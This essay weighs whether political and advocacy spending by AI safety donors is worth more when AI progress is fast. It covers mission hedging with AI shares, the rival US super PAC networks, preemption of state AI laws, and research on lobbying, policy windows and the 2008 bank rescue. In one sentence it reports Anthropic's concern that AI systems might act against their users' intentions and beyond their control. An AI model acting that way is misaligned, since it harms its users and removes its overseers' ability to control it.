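# The value of political and advocacy spending when AI progress is fast

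## What does it mean for political money to be worth more?

Companies, wealthy individuals and nonprofits spend money on politics and advocacy to shape the laws that govern artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, this spending grew quickly from 2025 on. AI investors and executives set up a large campaign fund for candidates friendly to the industry, and people worried about AI's dangers set up a rival network. Both spent heavily before the November 2026 midterm elections. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026), the pro-AI committees struggled to turn money into victories in those elections.

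Safety donors are the people and organisations that fund politics to get stronger safeguards on AI, and some of them work at AI companies. They have to decide how much to spend and when. According to one argument, political money does the most good in a fast-progress world, where AI capabilities advance much sooner or more steeply than most people expect, because fast progress produces crises and crises make policy easy to change.

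### A donor with $10 million

Suppose a donor has set aside $10 million for AI policy. If the donor spends it now, it could pay for a team of lobbyists in Washington for several years or for advertising in a handful of congressional races. The donor could also invest the money and spend it in a year when AI is progressing fast.

Choosing between these options means comparing their marginal value, which is the good one more dollar would do given what everyone else is already spending. Average value is a poor guide to marginal value. A movement's first lobbyist may get a clause into a bill, but the fortieth television advert in one House district probably changes nobody's vote, even if the campaign as a whole was well worth its cost.

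The value of an extra dollar of political spending is roughly how much it raises the chance that a good policy passes (or a bad one fails), multiplied by how much good that outcome does. Both factors can depend on how fast AI progresses, and one can rise while the other falls. If progress is fast, lawmakers may be more willing to act, and fewer other donors will have had time to organise. But opponents may be spending far more, and there may be nobody competent left to hire. A rule for the most capable models also does more good if dangerous models are a year away than if they are twenty years away, unless it comes too late to matter.

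Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (also circulated as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*) makes the same comparison for AI safety work in general. If AI research becomes fully automated only by 2045, people working on safety will have had two more decades to gather resources and understanding. They may also lack good ways to spend the money, because the field has become crowded or because the important decisions have moved to China. The lack of good ways to spend money is a reason to favour fast worlds, where less other money is going to the same work. The essay adds that people tend to ask where they can most reduce the risk of an AI takeover and forget to ask how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented, even though a large reduction in risk is worth less if a poor future follows.

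Whether a donor should spend $10 million now or hold it depends partly on how much good a dollar will do later and how much of the money can be spent in time. As an invented example, count the good that a dollar does today as 1 unit. Suppose the $10 million grows to $11 million over two years, the chance of fast AI progress by then is 30%, and a dollar does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 0.8 if it is slow. Holding the money is then worth the equivalent of $16.1 million today, well above the $10 million from spending it now. If the donor could spend only half the money in time under fast progress, the figure would drop to $11.1 million. It would drop by the same amount if all the money could be spent in time but each dollar did 1.5 units of good under fast progress instead of 3. If both happened, the figure would be $8.6 million, and spending the money now would be better.

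Models of how quickly to spend on AI safety mostly favour spending sooner. In the toy model of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a donor who expects human-level AI within a decade should spend 5% of the fund each year for that decade, then 1–2% a year if it still has not appeared. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who spends to build up safety research and influence over AI development. According to the paper, a schedule of just over 1% a year, which earlier writers had suggested, could be up to 40% worse than the best schedule.

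If political influence is a stock that builds slowly, through relationships and reputation, then a donor who waits for the year when AI progress is fast will have none when it arrives. The case for waiting depends on donors being able to turn money into influence on short notice.

### Why donors ask about AI shares

A donor who waits must also decide what to own in the meantime. Mission hedging means holding assets that pay off when the problem the donor cares about gets worse. The usual example is a climate donor who owns oil shares. If the oil industry thrives and the climate suffers, the donor has more money to spend on climate work. The equivalent for AI is owning shares in AI companies.

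The logic rests on an identity that *When to diversify*, an essay on investing in order to give, sets out: the total good a donor does equals the future value of the portfolio multiplied by the impact of each dollar. Write V for the portfolio's value and M for the impact per dollar. Then, on average across possible futures,

E[V × M] = E[V] × E[M] + Cov(V, M).

The covariance term is positive when the portfolio tends to be worth more in futures where a dollar does more good. A hedger accepts a lower average return to get a larger covariance.

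Suppose the donor could hedge by putting the $10 million in a fund of AI shares, which would turn it into $16 million in the fast world and $8.5 million in the slow one. The average is $10.75 million, slightly less than the $11 million from ordinary investments, so the fund would be the worse investment if a dollar did the same good in both worlds. But if a dollar has an impact of 3 in the fast world and 0.8 in the slow one, the fund produces the equivalent of $19.2 million, compared with $16.1 million from ordinary investments.

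The claim that money does more good in fast worlds is separate from the claim that AI shares are underpriced, though the two are easy to confuse. The first is about the impact of a dollar and the second is about the market's forecast, so a donor can consistently accept either one and reject the other. Suppose the donor puts the chance of a fast world at 50% while market prices imply 30%. By the donor's estimate, the AI fund now averages $12.25 million, and buying it makes sense whatever the money is for, even malaria nets. A donor whose AI shares have tripled has learned something about the market, but not whether Congress has become easier to persuade.

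The value of a donor's money also depends on other donors' portfolios. *When to diversify* warns of a large penalty for concentrating in the same companies and sectors as fellow donors, because if everyone grows rich in the same year, the best opportunities fill up and the next dollar achieves less. This is a concern in AI politics. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the main safety network, said that it had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). People who work in technology often hold shares in their employers, so many safety donors are probably already hedged without having chosen to be.

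### The argument, step by step

The case for expecting political money to be worth more in fast worlds has four premises:

1. Fast AI progress causes crises, such as accidents, large cyberattacks or sudden job losses.
2. Crises open policy windows, short periods in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that policy can change.
3. Money moves policy more inside a window than outside one.
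4. Safety donors can spend in time, and their opponents do not outbid them.

If all four premises hold, an extra dollar from a safety donor does more good in a fast-progress world than in a slow one. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. If any premise is false, political money could still do good, but this argument would no longer be a reason to expect it to be worth more than usual.

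Some early evidence supports the first half of the chain. Carson told CNBC in July 2026 that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them as worries grew about powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable. That same month Congressman Scott Peters, backing a new AI safety bill, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Both men were advocates, so they had a reason to stress urgency. More bills also don't necessarily lead to a law, and CNBC judged that no AI legislation was likely to pass in 2026 because lawmakers had so few working days left.

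The argument depends most on the third premise, which is easily confused with the second. A crisis can make policy change more likely while making money less useful. If voters are frightened and both parties want to act, a law may pass whether or not anybody pays for adverts, in which case a donor's extra dollar achieves almost nothing. The argument holds only if the crisis leaves the outcome open and money can change it.

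The premises also don't determine whether policy becomes stricter or looser. An accident at an American company might lead to stricter rules, while a sudden Chinese lead in AI might persuade Congress to remove rules, which would give industry groups their own opportunity to influence policy.

Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't settle when to spend the money. The policy window in premise 2 requires a ready proposal, and someone has to pay for drafting it beforehand. A dollar spent in a quiet year may therefore have its effect in a later crisis. If so, the donor should believe that money matters most in worlds where AI progress is fast and still spend much of it early.

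### What the money can pay for

Lobbying is paid work to persuade officials directly about policy. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

Hard money goes directly to a candidate's campaign, and the law caps what each donor may give. Companies often collect it from their staff through a political action committee, or PAC. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, formed one in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the PAC would use voluntary employee contributions to give to candidates of both parties.

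A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from individuals, unions and corporations, as Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* explains, and may spend without limit on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Much of its effect may be on politicians who are not in the race. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that a major aim of the AI super PACs is to send a message to other candidates who are thinking of taking a side.

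Nonprofit advocacy usually runs through a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit and do some election work, usually without naming its donors. Public First Action, the centre of the safety network, is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). On the industry's side, Build American AI runs adverts about issues instead of candidates, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

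Public education, which includes research, events and media that inform people about AI, is the least partisan use of the money. Donors can fund it through a 501(c)(3), a charity that takes tax-deductible gifts, may lobby only within limits and must stay out of elections. They can also give to another kind of group with conditions on how the money is used. In July 2026 Anthropic brought its total support for Public First Action to $40 million, all for public education and policy and none for influencing elections (Anthropic 2026). Such a condition restricts the gift more than the recipient, which can move its other money into campaigns.

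### What the two camps want

Leading the Future is the industry's main super PAC network. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and at its launch it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Public First Action prioritizes more public visibility into AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and regulation of the gravest risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic (2026) explained its first gift to the group by pointing out that criminals already use AI to automate cyberattacks, that AI might help people make dangerous weapons, and that AI systems might act against their users' intentions and beyond their control.

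"For" and "against" regulation are poor labels for the two sides. CNBC found that both groups support some guardrails and overlap on matters such as protecting children online. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that all three Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed in May 2026 had said AI needs regulation.

The two sides divide over preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework and warns that a patchwork of state rules would crush innovation. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Safety donors answer that the states have acted while Congress has stalled, so preemption without a strong federal standard would leave very little in force. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states made a similar case against the preemption clause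 of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Neither position is absolute. Carson accepts preemption as natural if Congress passes a comprehensive law. Leading the Future backed New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish their safeguards, but only after the governor had weakened its reporting duties and penalties. The group still campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed the stronger version.

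Compromise is possible in Congress too. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft AI bill that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it preempts state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules cover, and leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the draft.

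Safety donors in this dispute are trying both to protect state laws from federal preemption and to win new federal safeguards. State laws stay in force if Congress does nothing, so the industry needs a new law to preempt them, while the safety camp needs one to create federal safeguards. A crisis that makes policy easier to change would help pass the safeguards but also put the state laws at risk, possibly in the same bill.

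## What does political money buy in ordinary times?

A donor who expects money to influence policy more during a crisis needs to know how much it influences policy in ordinary times. Political scientists and economists have studied this for half a century, mostly in the United States, and have usually found smaller effects than the public assumes. A small effect can still be worth paying for if the policy matters enough, and some of the best-known negative results don't rule out such an effect.

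### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock noticed that American campaigns cost about $200 million, while the government decisions supposedly for sale were worth hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) updates the comparison with figures from the 2000 election. Defence contractors and their staff gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, in a year when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. By one estimate, contributions of $192,000 in 1985 preserved a sugar subsidy worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

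If returns like that were normal, companies would keep giving until the returns fell. Instead, 40% of the Fortune 500 had no PAC at all, and only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 papers on PAC money and votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donors' interests. They also ran their own test, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members for voting its way between 1978 and 1994. In the simplest version, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a member with one from the other party moved the score by more than 30. When they compared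 each member only with the same member in other years, which removes the influence of fixed beliefs, the effect of money disappeared.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think most political giving resembles giving to public radio, in that people give because they care, can afford it and have friends who ask. Individuals gave nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, and their average gift was about $115. This explanation suits small donors but is less convincing for large corporate gifts such as Anthropic's to Public First Action. The data also predate super PACs, and a study of floor votes misses any effect money has on a bill before the vote.

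### Ninety-eight issues

Studies of lobbying tend to pick famous fights, which are unusual. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) sought a random sample of issues. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

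Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Of the 40 changes after four years, 27 were significant and 13 were modest.

The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%, both close to chance. Baumgartner and colleagues found an effect only when they combined all of a side's resources into one index, subtracted its opponents' resources, and analysed defenders of the status quo separately from challengers. The table gives the estimated chance that a side had what it wanted after two years, depending on how its resources compared with its opponents'.

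| Side | Weak resources (20th percentile) | Strong resources (80th percentile) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending the status quo | 76% | 94% | 18 points |
| Seeking change | 17% | 32% | 15 points |

These estimates are rough because they come from only 63 defending sides and 107 challenging ones, and nobody assigned the resources at random. They suggest that a large advantage in resources helps, but only 19 of the 98 issues had a big gap between the two sides. Challengers with a big advantage won 5 times out of 12, and defenders with one won 6 times out of 7.

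### How money can matter without predicting the winner

Suppose two sides each spend $5 million on a bill and each has a 50% chance of winning, but either side's chance would drop to 20% if it alone stopped spending. The money matters a great deal to both sides. But a researcher who looked at a hundred such bills would find no correlation between spending and success, because the two sides spent the same amount on every bill and each won about half the time.

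Washington looks somewhat like this example. In the 98-issue study, the more resources one side of an issue had, the more the other side tended to have, with a correlation of about 0.4, because a serious push for change brings out serious opposition. Groups also team up, which narrows the gap in resources between the sides. When PhRMA, the drug industry's wealthy trade association, fought a proposal to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs in Africa, its opponents included ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. Other citizen groups joined ACT UP's side and made the contest much less lopsided. After Congress dropped the proposal, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

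Money also goes where the outcome is in doubt. Opponents seldom fight a proposal that has no chance, and supporters needn't spend much on one that is sure to pass. The same thing happens in elections. *Betting on the right horse* uses data on House races from 1974 to 2024 and finds that corporate contributions rose in districts where the incumbent died, which can turn a safe seat into a competitive one. Heavy spending is therefore often a sign of a hard fight, and a side that spends heavily can lose often even if its money helped every time.

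Studies of attempts to change policy can also miss influence that groups gained earlier. Banks had long ago secured a system in which they made student loans and the federal government guaranteed repayment. They only needed to keep that system, so such a study would miss most of what their influence had achieved. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) similarly argues that total spending on the two sides may cancel out while a few entrenched groups still tend to get the policies they want.

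All of this explains how there could be a real effect despite a weak correlation, but it doesn't show that there is one. To show that, researchers need either an experiment or a model of how the two sides respond to each other.

### Tiny changes in the odds, large returns

Kang (2015) built such a model in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. She followed 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–2008. She tracked individual provisions instead of whole bills because a provision from a failed bill can reappear in another. Congress put a solar tax credit into the 2008 bank bailout this way. Only 45 of the 538 policies became law.

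In Kang's model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each decide which policies to lobby on and how much to spend, knowing that the others are doing the same. Kang used data on who lobbied, how much they spent in total, and which policies passed to estimate the effect of the spending. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points.

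Where both sides lobbied, opposing spending cancelled out only about 20% of the effect, and the estimated effect would have been tiny even without opposition. Kang's result is evidence against the hopeful reading of the 98 issues, that each side's money has a large effect and looks weak only because the other side's money offsets it.

Yet lobbying was a good investment for the companies because the policies were worth so much. Kang estimated the average return at 137–152%. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 per policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. Raising the odds of a good outcome by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $802,000, well over the cost. The policy values are estimates from the model, since companies rarely reveal what a policy is worth to them. Kang also took the list of proposals as given, so her figures leave out any influence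 lobbyists had over what reached Congress.

The effect may be far larger on a single important bill. Researchers at EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, studied Waxman-Markey, a bill Congress considered in 2009 and 2010 to cap American greenhouse gas emissions. They used prediction markets to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose and compared this with what it spent on lobbying. They concluded that lobbying had cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points and that companies' average return on lobbying was above 400%.

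Twelve points is more than 200 times Kang's average, but both results can be right. More than 70% of Kang's policies never reached the floor of either chamber, and no plausible amount of lobbying would have saved most of them. Waxman-Markey was a major bill with a real chance of passing, and the 12 points are the combined effect of everybody's lobbying. The average effect of lobbying may therefore greatly understate its effect on a bill that could go either way. The case for waiting for a crisis depends largely on whether crises produce more such bills.

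### What a donation gets

Access is easier to measure than influence, and the best evidence on it comes from an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, asking for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose a third of the offices to be told that the visitors were donors. The emails to the other offices described them only as local constituents.

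Donors met more important people when the office knew they were donors. Of the 64 offices that knew, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the other 127. For senior staff of any kind, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. The chance of getting any meeting was similar (48.4% and 43.3%), and the difference could easily be due to luck.

The percentages are based on few meetings, since only eight offices in one group and three in the other offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff. Still, a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance. The treatment was also mild, because the two groups' emails differed by only a few words and never suggested that the visitors had given to the legislator in question. Kalla and Broockman suspect that people who write large cheques and know the legislator personally get at least as much access.

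We can't tell from the experiment whether the meetings changed anything. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and Congress never voted on it. A donor who pays for access gets a chance to make an argument to somebody senior, who may not be persuaded.

Companies tend to contribute to politicians who already agree with them, which makes it harder to establish what they get in return. The energy industry gave nearly $1 million to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but Trump had backed the industry from the start. As the economist Jörg Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017), nobody knows what would have happened without the donations.

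Spenkuch, Anthony Fowler and Haritz Garro avoided this problem by looking at very close elections, where luck partly decides the winner. If politicians repay their donors, a company's share price should rise when a candidate it funded barely wins and fall when that candidate barely loses. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they reported no such difference across nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies. A second test, which used betting odds to track Senate campaigns, gave almost identical results.

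Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch could rule out gains above 0.3% of a company's value, which is $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. If a $10,000 gift earned such a company $1 million, the return would be a hundredfold, but their method would not detect it. They acknowledge that giving could still be profitable. Their study is good evidence that donors don't routinely make fortunes from giving, but it is weak evidence about whether an extra dollar is well spent.

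Other studies of share prices reach conflicting results. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, looked at close special elections, whose effects are easier to separate from other news because they are held on their own dates. Companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7–6.8% of their value. I can't reconcile this with the much larger study, and a gain of several percent from one seat in Congress is hard to believe.

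*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examines changes in the law that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving and finds no apparent effect on the share prices of companies that give heavily. Lobbying may be worth more to companies than contributions are. When Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007, the shares of companies that lobby lost 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*.

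Small contributions may have the most influence on narrow decisions that a few officials control. In *Power Play*, Van Orden studied what happened after states relaxed their limits on contributions from electric utilities. The utilities gave only about $45,000 more a year, and state regulators then authorised about $4 million a year in additional returns for them.

### Helping allies do their work

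Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists are usually helping these allies pursue goals they already share. Time with allies would be wasted if the aim were to buy votes or change minds. A legislator who wants to influence a bill has to draft text, negotiate and round up colleagues, and has too little time and too few staff to do this for every issue they care about. Lobbyists provide free research, political intelligence and labour on the issue they lobby on, so a friendly legislator gets more done on it without changing their opinions.

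The theory explains why congressional offices welcome think tanks and public interest groups that have no PAC and few members to mobilise. It also fits what Baumgartner and colleagues heard in their interviews. In one case, an outside group supplied lists of undecided members of Congress, and a sympathetic legislator and his staff did much of the persuading. Support from committee leaders or senior agency officials was more consistently associated with success than money was, though the association was weak.

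Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns that it is hard to tell allies from opponents in the data, so the pattern supports any one theory less strongly than it seems to. But if Hall and Deardorff are even partly right, a safety donor could do more by paying for technical experts to help a senator who already wants AI safeguards than by trying to convert a hostile one. This help requires an ally, and it won't produce a majority when too few legislators are willing to support safeguards.

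### Blocking and changing

A bill has to get through committees, votes in two chambers and normally the president, while its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill faces five hurdles and has a 70% chance of clearing each, its overall chance of passing is about 17%. A supporter who could guarantee success at one hurdle would raise that to 24%, while an opponent who could guarantee failure at one would reduce it to zero. Defending the status quo also takes less work. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that its supporters engaged in far fewer lobbying activities than challengers did.

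An extra dollar isn't always worth more in defence. Defenders in the 98-issue study won far more often, but strong resources improved their chances by 18 percentage points and challengers' chances by nearly as much, 15 points. Kang found a much bigger difference. In the most favourable circumstances, $3 million spent by a supporting coalition raised a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 points, while the same amount spent by an opposing coalition lowered it by 1.19 points. To break even, a supporter would need the policy to be worth $6 billion, and an opponent would need its defeat to be worth about $250 million.

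Kang's estimate for opponents is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and she notes that the asymmetry may disappear in a different model. However, the climate study is consistent with her main result. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that companies that expected to lose from Waxman-Markey lobbied significantly more effectively than those that expected to gain.

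Safety donors are challengers when they seek federal safeguards and defenders when they protect state AI laws from preemption. On these figures, defence looks cheaper, but defenders may have to win repeatedly. Farm groups that wanted to trade with Cuba, for example, reintroduced their legislation in every Congress from 2001, though it never came close to passing. A challenger who wins has the advantage of the status quo from then on, so one federal law could be worth many successful defences.

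In the 98-issue study, a resource advantage helped challengers over two years but made no detectable difference over four. This may be noise in a small sample, or it may mean that money mostly brings forward changes that would have come anyway. A two-year head start is a modest gain for many policies, but it could be most of the value of a rule on dangerous AI systems if AI progress is fast.

The defender's advantage also depends heavily on the president. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders had an 88% chance of keeping the status quo for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Donors defending state AI laws can't count on the usual odds if the White House wants those laws gone.

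## Does money buy more during a crisis?

Lobbying barely changes the odds of most policies, but it seems to matter much more for the few bills that could go either way. Spending in a crisis makes sense if crises produce more of these bills. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why they would. The evidence on what money buys during a crisis is more limited, and most of it concerns companies that were asking the government for cash.

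### How a policy window opens

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly take up subjects they have ignored for years. Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers working on health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he concluded that three processes run mostly independently of one another.

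Officials live with many bad conditions and treat only some as problems that the government should fix. A worsening statistic or a disaster can change which ones they choose. Meanwhile, specialists write and rework proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Most proposals are dropped, and those that last tend to look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Elections, new appointments and shifts in the national mood follow their own timetable.

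A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. Someone then has to take a ready proposal to officials who are willing to act and present it as a solution to the problem. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. American supporters of public transport, for example, kept much the same proposal for federal funding and waited for a problem that would get it adopted. They first offered it as a cure for traffic jams, then as a cure for air pollution, and in the 1970s as a way to save energy.

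Windows for policy change close when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when the event fades from the news, or when sympathetic people leave their posts. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law expires or a new president takes office, so a donor can prepare for them without forecasting AI progress.

The theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because an observer can say that a window opened and somebody was ready if a law passes, or that the politics weren't right if it fails. Kingdon was also mainly explaining how subjects reach the government's agenda, and many subjects reach it without leading to a law.

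### Long calm, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of policy in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and found long periods of stability broken by short bursts of large change. In a stable period, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls a policy, helped by the policy's favourable public image. Critics break that control by changing the image and by finding other institutions that will hear them. Early successes attract more critics, so change speeds up.

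Nuclear power is their best-known case. In the 1950s a federal commission, one congressional committee and the industry ran nuclear policy with little opposition. Critics then raised doubts about safety before courts, state regulators and other committees. Orders for new American reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Much of the political work came before the accident, which people often blame for the industry's decline.

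If policy mostly moves in rare jumps, a study of lobbying over a few quiet years will miss many of the moments when money might have mattered most. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on studies of ordinary lobbying.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He found that such events lead to more policy change when an organised group is ready to use them. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for research and better building rules. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly responded to them with relief money.

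Sometimes most of the work on a law is done before a crisis. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The following year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, using ideas from many earlier bills.

### When a window raises the value of a dollar

None of these theories implies that money works better in a window. Suppose a bill must clear five hurdles to become law, and a donation can raise its chance of clearing one of them by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. The numbers below are invented.

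| Situation | Chance at each hurdle | Chance of becoming law | Gain from the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 70% at all five | 17% | 1.2 points |
| Crisis, outcome open | 90% at all five | 59% | 3.3 points |
| Crisis, almost everyone agrees | 99% at all five | 95% | 1.0 point |
| Crisis, one opponent in the way | 90% at four, 5% at one | 3% | 0.2 points, if spent at one of the four |

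When a crisis leaves a bill's outcome uncertain, a donation is worth almost three times as much as in a quiet year, because the bill is less likely to fail for other reasons. When almost everyone agrees on the bill, the donation adds little. When one powerful opponent is blocking the bill, the donation is worth less than in a quiet year unless it can move that opponent, even though most of Washington may be talking about the bill. Donors need to know which kind of crisis they face, and they can't learn this by counting headlines or new bills.

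### The bank rescue of 2008

Researchers can test the value of influence in a crisis when the government hands out benefits quickly and some recipients are better connected than others. In October 2008, weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury used part of TARP's money for the Capital Purchase Program, which invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions.

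*The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) covers 529 publicly traded companies eligible for this programme, leaving out eight very large ones that the Treasury funded at the start. Of these companies, 424 applied and 337 won approval. Regulators approved 91.7% of the applicants that had lobbied on relevant issues and 79.3% of the others.

Differences in size and financial health could explain some of that gap. After adjusting for these and other factors, Duchin and Sosyura estimated that having a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator raised the chance of approval by 9.1 percentage points. Being headquartered in the district of a House member on a key finance committee added 6.3 points. A large increase in lobbying (one standard deviation, relative to the company's size) added 7.6 points, and a similar increase in campaign contributions added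 5.0. Only about 36 companies (6.8%) had lobbied on these issues, so the lobbying estimate depends on a small group.

*Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* (Blau, Brough and Thomas, 2013) found that politically active firms were more likely to get TARP money, got more of it and got it sooner. Firms received $486–586 in support for every dollar they had spent on lobbying in the five years before the rescue.

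That figure overstates the return, because the Treasury was buying shares and the banks had to pay dividends on them. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescue, estimated in 2009 that in the largest Capital Purchase Program deals the Treasury received securities worth about $78 for every $100 it paid. If the same discount applied throughout, the subsidy was worth roughly $107–129 per dollar of lobbying. That is still a very large return, but the electric utilities that Van Orden studied gained about $89 in authorised returns for each extra dollar they contributed, without a crisis. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that companies may do well whenever a few officials decide how much each one gets, whether or not there is an emergency.

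### Did influence cause the bailouts?

Companies choose whether to lobby, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect what they receive. Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, argues that riskier banks had more reason to lobby and more need of a bailout, so banks that lobbied would be bailed out more often even if lobbying had no effect. Comparing banks that lobbied with those that didn't could also understate lobbying's effect, because regulators were looking for banks healthy enough to survive.

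Companies that lobbied might simply have been better run or better informed. To check this, Duchin and Sosyura tested connections that should have been useless: connected directors who had left before the crisis, local legislators who had left the relevant committee, lobbying aimed at unrelated agencies, and contributions to challengers who lost in 2008. If better management or information explained approval, these connections should have predicted it too, but none made much difference.

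Vukovic used close elections in November 2008, midway through the bailout. When a candidate wins by less than one percentage point, luck largely determines who takes office, and therefore which companies have a connection in office. Among companies that received TARP money, a narrow win by a connected politician increased a company's bailout by about 13%. Few races are that close, and the design can't show whether connections helped companies get money in the first place. Still, this is better evidence of causation than comparing companies that lobbied with companies that didn't.

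Lobbying also seems to have helped banks win government auctions of failed banks during the crisis. *Winning Connections?* estimates that lobbying raised a bidder's chance of winning by 26.4 percentage points. It also estimates that this lobbying cost the government's deposit insurance fund $7.4 billion.

### The stimulus of 2009

In early 2009 Congress passed a stimulus package. Adelino and Dinc (2014), in *Corporate distress and lobbying*, studied companies outside finance and measured their financial health by the price of insurance against their default. Weaker companies lobbied more, and companies that spent more on lobbying were more likely to receive stimulus funds.

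The first of these findings makes the second harder to interpret. If weak companies lobby because they need help, the ones that spend most on lobbying may also apply for more grants and work harder on their applications.

In *Political Connections, Allocation of Stimulus Spending, and the Jobs Multiplier*, Choi, Penciakova and Saffie (2021) matched stimulus grants to companies' contributions in state legislative races. They compared companies whose candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost, to separate the effect of a connection from other differences. Connected companies were 38% more likely to secure a grant, so a company with a 10% chance would move to about 14%.

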